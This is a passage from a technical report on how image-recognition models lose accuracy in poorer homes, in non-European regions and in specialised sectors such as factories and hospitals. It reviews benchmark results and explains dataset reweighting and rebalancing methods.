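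Gustafson and colleagues tested several other kinds of network, trained with or without labels on up to a billion images. Most lost about as much accuracy on photos from poorer homes as CLIP did.

### Progress on standard benchmarks

Accuracy on ImageNet rose greatly between 2010 and 2023. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) asked how much of this progress carried over to homes around the world. They tested 98 models, from early networks to large versions of CLIP, and plotted each model's accuracy on other datasets against its accuracy on ImageNet.

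For each percentage point of accuracy models gained on ImageNet, they gained an average of 1.44 points on three standard robustness tests, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses. They gained only 0.53 points on Dollar Street.

Part of this difference may come from Dollar Street's labels. If the dataset labels a clay pot "refrigerator", a model can get much better at recognising pots without scoring any higher. One network in the study got 23% of the Dollar Street photographs right, but 77% after the researchers retrained its last layer on other photographs from the dataset.

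Richards and colleagues also compared regions on Dollar Street and found that accuracy in Europe rose almost twice as fast as accuracy in Africa. The gap between them roughly tripled from the weakest models to the best, but this overstates the change, because a model that gets almost everything wrong can't have a large gap. Among reasonably accurate models, the gap grew only a little. It averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, a widely used family of older networks, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model.

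Comparing Europe with Africa on the Dollar Street dataset partly means comparing rich homes with poor ones. In the version that Gustafson and colleagues describe, 55% of the African images come from low-income homes, and none of the European images do.

The gaps were smaller on GeoDE than on Dollar Street, at 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model. People who take photographs for an online project are probably better off than the poorest families in Dollar Street, which might explain some of the difference. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the size of the gap on GeoDE.

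### Newer models

Recent results seem to conflict on whether better models widen the gap. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) tested 27 ImageNet classifiers on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. It scored each model by how much more similar its outputs were for pairs of ImageNet pictures from the same category than for pairs from different categories. Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate on Dollar Street, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for richer homes and 0.78 for poorer ones.

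Better models gained more percentage points in richer homes than in poorer ones. A model's score had a correlation of 0.75 with its absolute income gap and −0.38 with its relative gap. With 27 models, the second correlation falls just short of significance. Suppose one model gets 40% right in poor homes and 60% in rich ones, and a better model gets 50% and 75%. The absolute gap grows from 20 points to 25, but both models are 1.5 times as accurate in rich homes as in poor ones.

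These 27 models are conventional classifiers. They were tested on photographs from homes with monthly incomes of $210 to $1,841, which left out the poorest homes, where DeVries and colleagues found the lowest accuracy.

Results for stronger networks suggest the opposite. *DINOv3* (2025) reports Dollar Street accuracy for three large networks trained mainly on unlabeled images. SEERv2 is the oldest and DINOv3 the newest.

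| Network | Low income | Medium income | High income | Gap, high to low | Errors in low-income homes per error in high-income homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 26.9 points | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 23.1 points | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 21.3 points | 3.3 |

The gap in percentage points shrank by about a fifth from the first network to the last. The two sets of results may well be compatible. While a model still fails on many photographs from rich homes, improvements can help most there. Once accuracy on those photographs reaches about 90%, there is little room for improvement, so accuracy on photographs from poorer homes starts to catch up. But models still make more than three times as many errors on photographs from poorer homes as on those from rich ones, and this ratio has not fallen (last column).

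Larger web-scale datasets help somewhat. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that as the training data grew to 100 billion examples, the largest model's error fell from 64.6% to 53.7% on one of two Dollar Street tests and from 50.0% to 47.4% on the other. These are averages over all incomes, so they don't show whether the extra data narrowed the gap between income groups.

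SigLIP 2 (2025), which Nwatu and colleagues tested, appears to be the newest image-text model with a published comparison by income. No such comparison seems to have been published for the multimodal assistants in use in late 2026. The nearest evidence concerns guessing where a photograph was taken, a task at which general multimodal models now match specialised ones. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy was higher in North America and Western Europe than in under-represented areas, and another on which guesses within South Korea skewed towards cities. But locating a photograph is a different skill from recognising the objects in it, and a model could name everything in a Ghanaian kitchen without knowing that the kitchen was in Ghana. A developer who builds the household-objects app on one of these assistants would have to measure its accuracy by region and income, because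 older models' results don't show how accurate the assistant is.

### Street scenes

Outdoor scenes let researchers ask a more precise question, because a driving model has to find and outline each object as well as name it. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tokas and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 10,547 street photographs from six continents. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of streets in Germany and neighbouring countries.

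Each object's score was its intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect outline scores 1. If the model draws a good outline around a bus but calls it a car, the bus scores 0.

To separate naming errors from outlining errors, Nair and colleagues scored the models again after merging categories that look alike. They treated cars, buses and trucks as one category, motorcycles and bicycles as another, and pedestrians and riders as a third. If a model had called a bus a car, its score for that bus now depended only on how well it had outlined it. The table gives the average IoU for one of the models, which is built around a network called Swin-L.

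| Object | Europe | Africa | Europe, merged | Africa, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Bicycle | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Naming errors explain almost the whole gap between Europe and Africa for buses. Many African buses are minibuses, which look like large European cars or vans, and the model outlined them about as well as it outlined European buses. It also mistook motorcycles with thin wheels for bicycles. But merging classes, so that the name no longer matters, removed a little under half of the gap for motorcycles and only about 30% for trucks and riders.

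The African figures come from 154 photographs containing 80 buses, and they vary between models. An older detector, Faster-RCNN, scored higher on African buses than on European ones even before the merging. The collection also has too few images from some countries to compare countries within a continent.

Nair and colleagues suggest using broader labels, such as "four-wheeler", when a model has to work in a new region without retraining. Such labels might be enough to avoid a collision, but they would not show that a vehicle is a minibus, whose passengers may be about to step out.

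Differences between rich countries can also make models much less accurate. Nair and colleagues cite earlier work in which 3D detectors trained on German streets lost 36% of their performance on American ones, because cars in the two countries differ in size and shape.

### Missing images, harder photographs or ill-fitting labels

An obvious explanation for the errors in poorer homes is that training datasets contain few pictures of such homes. Basu and colleagues found that web collections have few pictures of African kitchens. The language of the search words also affects which scenes a collection includes. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" in Hindi and in English, the two searches returned very different scenes.

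Gustafson and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation and found little support for it. The number of training images in a category correlated only weakly with accuracy on Dollar Street (0.10 to 0.22). But they counted all stoves together, so their test doesn't show whether a dataset with many images of stoves includes any charcoal ones.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. Richards and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns the network's description of an image into a label. They used part of Dollar Street for retraining and the rest for testing. The gap between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. The unchanged layers had evidently captured enough about most of the objects to tell them apart, so most of the photographs can't have been too dark or cluttered to recognise.

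The retrained layer could have learned what objects in poorer homes look like, or only how Dollar Street uses words such as "refrigerator". The results on GeoDE help separate these possibilities, because GeoDE has its own categories and retraining used none of its pictures. The gap on GeoDE fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, and average accuracy rose from 65% to 77%. Learning from more varied pictures therefore seems to have helped beyond teaching the layer Dollar Street's labels, though this does not establish how well retraining works as a remedy.

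Ill-fitting labels clearly contribute too, but estimates of their number vary widely. Nwatu and colleagues had AI models describe each Dollar Street photograph, pick out the object that served the stated purpose and compare its name with the label. On average, 38% of the photographs in a category had a label that didn't match. That figure probably includes labels that were merely loose, such as "bed" for a straw mat.

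Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disagreed with the label for 18% of the photographs. When the researchers showed these disputed cases to people in several countries, those people rejected the label in about half of their answers, which suggests that roughly 9% of all the labels are wrong. People from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label about as often as outsiders did (49% and 47%), so ignorance of local customs doesn't explain most of the objections. However, even annotators from the region may not live like the poorest families in the dataset.

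The wording of a search can change the accuracy gap between richer and poorer homes, even when the model stays the same. Nwatu and colleagues had CLIP search for photographs using either a category's name ("bed") or its function ("object that provides a place to sleep"). For a category with 100 photographs, they counted how many of CLIP's 100 closest matches were correct. Describing the function instead of naming the category narrowed the gap by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP 2, the reduction was 11 points.

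Describing an object's function narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes, but it found fewer correct photographs overall. A search for something "that provides a means to clean oneself", meant to find toilet paper, also returned cleaning equipment. Combining name and function worked better, clearly improving results for poorer homes and making them only slightly worse for richer ones. Because the model and the photographs stayed the same, the wording of the searches must account for part of the gap.

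Many objects have no label in existing image datasets. Nwatu and colleagues searched the category lists of seven datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often in their new annotations, such as calabashes and earthen pots. Open Images, with almost 20,000 categories, included 61 of them, ImageNet eight, COCO two and GeoDE none, though some may appear under other names. A classifier limited to ImageNet's categories cannot output "calabash", however many photographs of calabashes its training data contains.

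The evidence that harder photographs cause the gap is weaker. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between image resolution and accuracy. Darker lighting and occlusion were more common among the errors, but nobody in these studies changed only the lighting. Dark rooms also tend to contain unfamiliar objects, so the objects may cause some of the errors that seem to come from the lighting.

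Texture is the only factor that has been tested in an experiment, although it is often a property of the object rather than the photograph. Gustafson and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photographs for which annotators had chosen texture as a factor, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. Those are only a tenth of the low-income photographs, so the improvement would raise overall accuracy on low-income photographs by about 0.4 points. Richards and colleagues found that a network with the same kind of training had a slightly larger accuracy gap between Europe and Africa than the standard one, 16.2 points instead of 15.2.

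Unfamiliar objects and ill-fitting labels therefore probably explain most of the gap on Dollar Street, and difficult photographs explain a smaller part. The 5.5 points that remained after retraining may come from poor lighting and clutter, but they may also come from details that the fixed layers never learned to detect.

The causes could account for different shares of the household-objects app's errors. Its developers could take a few hundred photographs from region C for which the app's answer was marked wrong, and ask local people to name the objects without seeing that answer. Wherever their name matches the app's, the test label was wrong. For the rest, the developers could photograph some of the same objects again in good light and without clutter. If the app still failed, the most likely cause would be too few objects of that kind in its training images.

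## How industry sector changes scenes and error rates

Rich and poor homes contain different things, but people photograph nearly all of those things with a phone from a few feet away. In a factory or a hospital, the camera, angle and purpose of the picture also change. General models make far more mistakes on such images, and public datasets contain few of them.

### What changes from one workplace to another

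The table gives typical examples, though every sector has exceptions.

| Setting | What the model has to find | View and distance | Sensor and light | Rare event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Kettles, stoves, toothbrushes | Phone at arm's length | Colour camera, uneven room light | An unusual object, such as a charcoal stove |
| Factory | Scratches, holes, faulty solder | Fixed camera close to the product | Colour camera, constant lamps | A defective part |
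| Farm | Crops, weeds, pests, often by species | Drone or tractor, from above | Colour or near-infrared, changing sunlight | The first signs of a disease |
| Hospital | Tumours, fractures, cells | Through the body or a microscope | X-ray, ultrasound, stained slides | A disease that few patients have |
| Warehouse | Cartons, pallets, forklifts | Camera on the ceiling or a vehicle | Colour or depth camera, dim aisles | A person in a forklift's path |

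Factory images can be very uniform. *Zero-Shot Learning in Industrial Scenarios* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rig that inspects glass containers for flaws such as bubbles and black spots. A conveyor belt brings each container to three cameras, the container turns 180 degrees, and three more cameras photograph the other side. All the pictures come from these fixed viewpoints. A model trained on web photographs has probably seen thousands of bottles but very few close-ups of bubbles in the glass.

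A general model can be almost useless on images from a different sensor. *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025) reports results for models finding cells in microscope images from a text description alone. Two detectors designed to find any named object had F1 scores of 0.04 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.06.

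A model's alarms are less reliable when the event it detects is rare. Suppose a factory checks 100,000 parts, of which 100 are defective. A model that catches 99% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is correct. On a test dataset in which half the parts were defective, 99% of the same model's alarms would be correct.

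### Why few of these images reach the public web

Web-scale datasets consist of pictures that somebody chose to publish. Manufacturers hide their production lines from competitors, hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, and power station operators have to consider security. People have no reason to post most other workplace images, such as routine photos of intact welds.

Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) argue in *DetPO* that general models' training data will always lack some images, because their owners keep them off the internet or because they were created after training. Studies of what people upload to AI assistants don't fill this gap, since the Copilot sample left out business accounts.

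Some workplace images are public. Roboflow Universe, a site where anyone can share image datasets, has more than 500,000 datasets, including medical, farming and manufacturing ones. Their quality varies. Wallace, Corley and Lwowski, who work for the drone-inspection company Zeitview, write in *InspectVLM* (2025) that in their experience many open inspection datasets have poor labels or contain only obvious defects.

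### Mean average precision

In most tests on workplace images, a model has to find objects as well as name them. It draws a box around each object and gives the box a label and, usually, a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its label is right and its intersection over union with the true box reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.

Suppose a set of photographs contains four cracks and a detector returns five boxes. From most to least confident, they are right, wrong, right, right and wrong, and the detector misses the fourth crack. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. It is 1/1 when the detector finds the first crack, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the missed crack counts as 0. Average precision is the mean of these four values:

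AP = (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.60

Standard software smooths the values first, which would give 0.63. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes and, in the usual version, over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Researchers often multiply it by 100. A looser version, mAP@50, uses only the 0.5 threshold.

A detector that found every object with no false alarms would have an mAP of only 30 if all its boxes had an overlap of 0.6, because they would pass only three of the ten thresholds. An mAP of 30 therefore doesn't mean that the model finds 30% of the objects. Multimodal assistants have a further disadvantage because they don't give confidence scores unless asked, so their wrong boxes can rank as high as their right ones.

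### A hundred specialised datasets

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) built the broadest public test of specialised images, *Roboflow100-VL*. They sorted the object-detection datasets on Roboflow Universe by number of user stars, then removed those with common classes, watermarks or only one main object per picture. They favoured datasets with class names that are hard to interpret, such as "DIP" (a finger joint) or "button", which could be on a shirt or a machine.

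Robicheaux and colleagues checked every dataset and labelled objects that the original makers had missed. GPT-4o drafted instructions for recognising each class, and people corrected them because the model often based them on the class name instead of the example pictures. The preparation took 1,693 hours. The resulting 100 datasets contain 564 classes, 164,149 images and almost 1.36 million labelled objects. The team used CLIP embeddings to sort the datasets into seven groups, so the groups only roughly match industries.

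GroundingDINO, a detector that searches for whatever the user names, scored 49.2 mAP on an earlier benchmark, ODinW-13, but about 16 on this one. Fine-tuning it on ten labelled examples per class raised the average to 33.3. Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, reached 41.9 with an open version of the same detector. They first trained only part of the network, then all of it, and averaged the predictions of several parallel layers.

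| Group | Classes | Images | GroundingDINO, no examples | Ten examples, 2025 | Ten examples, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora and fauna | 70 | 46,718 | 28.2 | 40.8 | 45.9 |
| Aerial | 29 | 11,627 | 21.8 | 31.8 | 41.5 |
| Other | 142 | 29,816 | 18.1 | 32.6 | 47.2 |
| Sports | 36 | 8,443 | 13.0 | 33.1 | 36.2 |
| Industrial | 122 | 29,758 | 10.3 | 37.5 | 46.7 |
| Documents | 88 | 21,418 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
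| Medical | 77 | 16,369 | 2.1 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| All | 564 | 164,149 | 15.7 | 33.3 | 41.9 |

Without examples, industrial images were much harder than images of plants and animals. After the 2026 fine-tuning, scores for the two groups were about equal, so most of the original gap seems to come from unfamiliar objects and names rather than from any inherent difficulty in reading factory images. Scores on medical images also improved but stayed far behind. On the most difficult medical datasets, GroundingDINO and the general model Qwen2.5-VL had scored under 2 without examples.

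Ten examples per class were still not enough to match small conventional detectors trained on each dataset's full training set. Those detectors averaged between 55 and 56.5.

Better descriptions can make up for some of the unfamiliar class names. Gare and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the benchmark, showed a model its own mistakes and had it rewrite the description of each class. In the new volleyball descriptions, a serve happens behind the service line and an attack at the net. On a subset of 20 datasets, these descriptions and better confidence scores raised Qwen3-VL's score from 11.9 to 21.6. But on the medical images its score fell from 0.7 to 0.2, so wording was evidently not the main problem there.

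### What the benchmark represents

Roboflow100-VL shows how well models perform on difficult images, but it is not a representative sample of what industry needs. Stars measure popularity among the site's visitors. The benchmark also leaves out common classes, including many things that businesses want to detect, such as people and trucks. ODinW-13 comes from the same site, so the gap between 49.2 and 16 is largely due to the choice of datasets for each benchmark. A warehouse that only needs to count trucks might get results closer to 49.2.

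Four of the seven people who created the benchmark work for Roboflow, which sells tools for building vision models. Roboflow's *Compare Vision AI Models Side by Side* (2026) recommends that customers with a fixed task train a small model on their own images and deploy it with Roboflow. The company therefore benefits from a benchmark on which general models fail and fine-tuning helps. But the data are public, and Yu and colleagues, who work elsewhere, got the same average of 15.7 without examples.

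### Newer general models

Gemini 3 Pro appears to be the strongest general model with a published score on these datasets. In March 2026, Gare and colleagues reported that it scored 21.9 on the 20-dataset subset when given only class names, and 26.4 with their descriptions and confidence scores. With the same additions, its medical score was 3.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 15.5 from class names a year earlier.

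General models also seem to learn less from a few examples than detectors do. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) argues that general models already encode much of what specialised fields need and mainly require better prompting. But in its main comparison, the best adapted version of Qwen3-VL scored 14.2 on the 20-dataset subset, and every method scored about zero on a set of dental images. Fine-tuned GroundingDINO had reached 33.3 on the same subset, and the winner of a 2025 contest had reached 50.1 overall and 42.8 on the medical datasets.

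Models from late 2026 are probably much better. In Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026), updated on November 10, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 84.7% mAP@50 for object detection and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.5%, though this is a different test. In Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra scored 63.6% with all ten thresholds. Roboflow doesn't break down the scores by sector, so a developer can't tell from them whether the newest models have become good at reading X-rays or only better at finding everyday objects.

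### One general model against three specialised ones

Wallace and colleagues tested whether a single vision-language model could replace the separate networks that inspection companies normally use. They fine-tuned Florence-2, a small general model, on 292,341 drone images of wind turbines, solar farms and buildings, which professional inspectors had labelled. They then compared the resulting model, InspectVLM, with a conventional network for each task.

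| Task | Conventional network | Its precision and recall | InspectVLM's precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an image shows damage | ResNet-50 | 62.1%, 59.3% | 73.6%, 89.5% |
| Locate cracks in turbines | Faster R-CNN | 46.1%, 43.7% | 16.5%, 19.8% |
| Locate parts such as vents and solar panels | Keypoint R-CNN | 36.6%, 68.9% | 34.1%, 60.7% |

InspectVLM was clearly better at judging a whole image and slightly worse at locating parts, but it failed at locating cracks. It sometimes drew a box around most of the image or reported cracks that weren't there. Wallace and colleagues suspect it handles fine detail poorly. It writes each position as text on a grid of 1,000 steps and, unlike Faster R-CNN, does not examine the image at several scales.

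The comparison somewhat favours the conventional networks, since each had only one task to learn while InspectVLM had three. Florence-2 is also very small by current standards, with 232 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the large assistants of late 2026. The conventional detector was not reliable either, missing more than half of the cracks even after training on images of exactly this kind.

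### A million factory defects

*Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMIOC-1M, the largest recent attempt to fill the gap for factories. The dataset was built with images from 47 companies and organisations. It has over a million samples of 351 types of defect, from torn cloth to damaged circuit boards, in 29 scenes.

Experts labelled 15% of the samples in detail. Two detectors labelled the rest, and experts then checked and corrected the matches between images and defect names. In a test on 6,000 randomly chosen images, new labels by three inspectors agreed almost perfectly with the automatic ones. People rarely draw boxes around tiny defects in exactly the same way, so with agreement this high, the inspectors may have started from the existing boxes.

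The best model, the team's own, scored 41.3 mAP on defect types it had trained on and 17.4 on types it had not. Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned and given an added module for drawing boxes, scored 38.9 on the types seen in training, slightly above the best conventional detector at 37.8. InspectVLM's trouble with cracks may therefore come more from how it produces boxes than from its being a general model.

Although MMIOC-1M is large, its images show damaged goods and materials, so it is of little use for detecting workers, forklifts or crops. It contains only ordinary colour images, but factories also use X-ray and thermal cameras to find defects below the surface.

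The dataset's proportions also differ from those on a production line. Each type of defect has between 1,000 and 30,000 images, depending on what the companies supplied rather than how often the defect occurs. Because the samples show defects, a developer would need separate images of intact products to count a model's false alarms.

Developers should also check whether a dataset's "samples" are images. An earlier version of the collection had "80K+" samples but only 21,836 images, because its makers counted each defect as a separate sample.

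### Differences within a sector

A dataset from the right sector is not guaranteed to be a good match. SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever object the user names, scored 20.7 mAP on the full aerial group of Roboflow100-VL and 32.3 on the aerial images in the 20-dataset subset. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) reports a score of 11.7 on another set of aerial images. These aerial scores span about 21 points, almost as much as the model's averages for the seven groups of Roboflow100-VL, which range from 2.0 for medical images to 23.4 for plants and animals. However, the aerial datasets also have different classes, so the images are not the only thing that varies.

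Error rates can differ between hospitals even when the task is the same. For the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue from three Dutch hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from a hospital it had not seen. Half the patches contained tumour, so guessing would have scored 50%. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, which changes the colours, and the network apparently relied on the colours from the first three.

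This example is probably worse than average, because the researchers chose the hospital whose images looked most different. At another new hospital, accuracy was 84.9%. The 93.2% is also inflated, because those patches came from the same slides as the training images. Still, the network's accuracy fell by 8 to 23 percentage points even though the sector, country and task stayed the same. Sourget and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem between two scanners in one hospital.

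Testing on a random sample of patches from all the hospitals would have hidden this problem. MMIOC-1M splits its samples by percentage, so images from one production line can end up in both the training and test sets. Its scores may therefore overstate performance at a factory that supplied no images. To estimate how well a model will work at new sites, developers have to keep whole sites out of training. The number of sites then matters more than the number of images, and five hospitals are a small sample even if they supply hundreds of thousands of patches.

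## Rebalancing and selecting from public datasets

Developers who can't collect new images can still change what a model learns from existing ones. They can discard images from overrepresented groups, repeat images from underrepresented ones, weight each image, select the subset that best suits their users, or drop the filters that removed the scenes they need. Dropping filters can add kinds of image that the dataset lacked, while the other methods only change how much each existing image counts.

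### Importance weighting

Training normally lowers the average loss over the dataset. If d_g is group g's share of the dataset and L_g is the model's average loss on that group's images, this average is

Σ d_g × L_g

The developers would rather lower the average over the user images, where the group has the share u_g:

Σ u_g × L_g

To get there, they multiply the loss on every image by its group's importance weight, w_g = u_g / d_g, and the dataset's own shares cancel out:

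Σ d_g × (u_g / d_g) × L_g = Σ u_g × L_g

If every user of the household-objects app sends the same number of photographs, the weights are 0.30 / 0.74 = 0.41 for region A, 0.40 / 0.22 = 1.82 for region B and 0.30 / 0.04 = 7.5 for region C. A photograph from C then counts 18.5 times as much as one from A. The same weights can correct a test score. If the app gets 10% of photographs wrong in A, 20% in B and 40% in C, its error rate on held-back public images would be 13.4%. Weighting those images gives 23%, which is the error rate users would experience.

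This works only if L_g is the same in both sums, so the dataset's images of a group must resemble the users' images of that group. If the 4,000 photographs from region C mostly show hotel kitchens, weighting by region would make hotel kitchens count for up to 30% of the training and do little to improve the model for people cooking at home. The categories must also capture the differences that affect accuracy, and the obvious categories may not. When Kalluri and colleagues balanced object categories between American and Asian photographs, most of the accuracy gap remained, because the objects and their surroundings also looked different.

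Every kind of user image must also occur in the dataset. If the dataset has no images from a group, d_g is zero and no weight can make up for it. Broad categories can hide this problem. Region C has 4,000 images and a usable weight, even if none of them shows a charcoal stove.

### What the weights cost

An average that depends heavily on a few images is less reliable. If the loss varies about equally within every group, the variance of a weighted average is proportional to Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)², where the sums run over all the images. For n equally weighted images, this is 1/n. The effective sample size is therefore

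n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The app's weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to about 310,000, so the effective sample size is about 32,300. The 4,000 photographs from region C contribute 225,000 of the 310,000, so this small group causes most of the loss in precision.

Developers can also reweight the dataset only partway. The second row of the table uses weights that move each region's share halfway from its share of the dataset to its share of users.

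| Approach | Shares of A, B and C in training | What the model trains on | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 74%, 22%, 4% | 100,000 images | 100,000 |
| Weight halfway | 52%, 31%, 17% | The same images, with weights of 0.70, 1.41 and 4.25 | 65,600 |
| Weight fully | 30%, 40%, 30% | The same images, with weights of 0.41, 1.82 and 7.5 | 32,300 |
| Repeat | 30%, 40%, 30% | 246,700 entries, all copies of the same images | 32,300 |
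| Discard | 30%, 40%, 30% | 4,000 images from A, 5,300 from B and 4,000 from C | 13,300 |

Discarding images wastes the most data, because region C's 4,000 images have to make up 30% of what remains. But it reduces the compute needed for training, and the loss is smaller than it looks in the table if many of region A's images are near-duplicates.

Repeating photographs has almost the same effect as weighting them. The model trains on each photograph from B about 4.5 times as often as on each one from A, and on each one from C 18.5 times as often. A network may memorise pictures that are repeated this much. If region C's photographs include three charcoal stoves, the network trains on those same three many times.

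The effective sample size measures how precisely the dataset can estimate the average loss among users. It doesn't predict the trained model's accuracy, because what the network learns about metal, handles and shadows from region A's photographs can still help it in region C. The effect of weights on a large network is also hard to predict. *Representation Matters* cites earlier work in which the effect varied with regularisation, the measures that keep a network from memorising its training images. When a network names every training image correctly, there is almost no loss for the weights to change.

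The experiments in *Representation Matters* kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the shares of two groups. One image task was to tell things that move through the air from things that move on land, with animals and vehicles as the groups. Another was to recognise malignant skin lesions, with older and younger patients as the groups. The experiments compared ordinary training with sampling the rarer group's images more often, and with a method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

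Both corrections helped most when one group had hardly any training images, and neither helped as much as a well-proportioned training set. Concentrating on the worst group lowered the groups' errors more than weighting did. Across a wide middle range of shares, the average error barely changed, but the individual groups' errors changed considerably. The app's developers could therefore probably give region C a larger share without losing much average accuracy. Weighting can also increase error, as it did on a task that involved predicting the ratings in book reviews.

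### Balancing several attributes at once

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), the best-known attempt to balance part of ImageNet, examines the dataset's 2,832 categories of people, such as "programmer" and "skier". The team found 1,593 of them offensive or potentially offensive, and most of the rest, such as "hobbyist", hard to picture. That left 158 categories, of which 139 had at least 100 images.

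Crowdworkers then recorded the apparent gender, skin color and age of the people in 100 random images from each category. On average, only 6.2% of the images in a category showed someone with dark skin. The team proposed a web tool that removes images of overrepresented groups until the remaining groups are equal in size. The tool would balance only one attribute at a time, and would work for 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin color and 81 by age. Balancing gender and skin color together would leave very few images.

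Suppose a category has 500 images, of which 31 show people with dark skin. Balancing the category equally across light, medium and dark skin would leave 93 images. If only ten of the 31 show women, balancing across all six combinations of skin color and gender would leave 60 images, with each combination just meeting the team's minimum of ten.

The app's developers would run out of images even sooner. Three regions, 500 kinds of object, five kinds of room and three levels of lighting make 22,500 combinations. Region C accounts for 7,500 of them and has 4,000 images, so at least 3,500 combinations would be empty. If the images were spread at random across the combinations, about 4,400 would be empty. Some combinations, such as an oven in a bathroom, hardly exist in real homes either, but the developers couldn't tell from the dataset which gaps were harmless. As Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard point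 out, the idea of a dataset as a miniature of the population stops being workable at this stage.

Survey statisticians often match each attribute separately, a method called raking. They adjust the weights until the region shares match, then until the room shares match. The second step slightly disturbs the region shares, so they repeat both steps until both sets of shares match. Raking needs far fewer images than matching every combination of attributes, but the resulting dataset can have the right share of images from region C and the right share of kitchens, yet almost no kitchens from region C.

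*Towards Fairer Datasets* also leaves the target to the user. Someone training a model to recognise activities might want equal numbers of men and women, while someone else might want census proportions. Neither the tool nor any weighting formula can determine the target, because u_g has to come from outside the dataset.

### When a larger share helps

*Representation Matters* models a group's error using the number of training images from that group, n_g, and the total number of training images, n:

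error_g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

The term with n_g shrinks as the dataset gains images of the group, and the term with n shrinks as it gains images of any kind. The error δ would remain even with unlimited data. The constants depend on the group and the task, and the researchers estimated them by training on many subsets of different sizes.

For animals in the air-or-land task, the term for the total number of images, n, was practically zero. Adding pictures of vehicles therefore did not help, while doubling the number of animal pictures cut the error by about 28% (exponent p = 0.47). For skin lesions, the total number of images mattered for younger patients but hardly at all for older ones. The app's developers would therefore have to find out whether photographs from region A help it in region C.

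Estimates from fitting this curve to a small pilot seem too unstable to calculate how many images each region needs. In a test on book reviews, the researchers used pilots of 5,000 reviews to calculate the best share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000. Ten repetitions gave answers between almost zero and 82%.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* instead examines whether a group's share will matter at all, based on how far apart the groups lie in a network's embeddings when only images with the same label are compared. In a simple demonstration, a network sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Changing the proportions of red and green digits made almost no difference, because colour had little effect on the network's embeddings. But accuracy on digits below five fell sharply when the training set contained few of them, since the network had to recognise each digit to classify it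 as odd or even.

The work also proves a limit for the case in which developers keep the embeddings fixed and retrain only a network's last layer on two datasets with different shares:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Here ε is the largest total variation between the two groups' embeddings for any one label. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, the group's accuracy can change by at most five points. A larger ε allows a larger effect but doesn't guarantee one.

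In the experiments, the greater the distance between groups, the more sensitive the results were to a group's share of the training data, including when the researchers retrained whole networks. In two large models for chest X-rays, balancing the training images by sex or race had little effect, but balancing them by imaging procedure or X-ray direction raised the groups' average accuracy by two or three points.

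Nobody tested this on geography, though the method would take little effort to try. The app's developers could compare the embeddings of stoves from region A with those from region C, do the same for kettles and toothbrushes, and focus on the objects with the largest distances. Some of those objects may not benefit from rebalancing, though. If a fixed network places charcoal stoves among plant pots, they will be far from other stoves, but increasing their share of the training data may not help the last layer tell them from plant pots.

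### When more images lower accuracy

*Representation Matters* reports a case where extra data made a model worse, although the paper's formula implies that this can't happen, because increasing either count only reduces the error. The training set had 16,965 skin-lesion images from several medical studies, and the largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of them. On images from the other studies, the model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 90.5% of the time when trained without SONIC and 89.0% of the time when trained with it.

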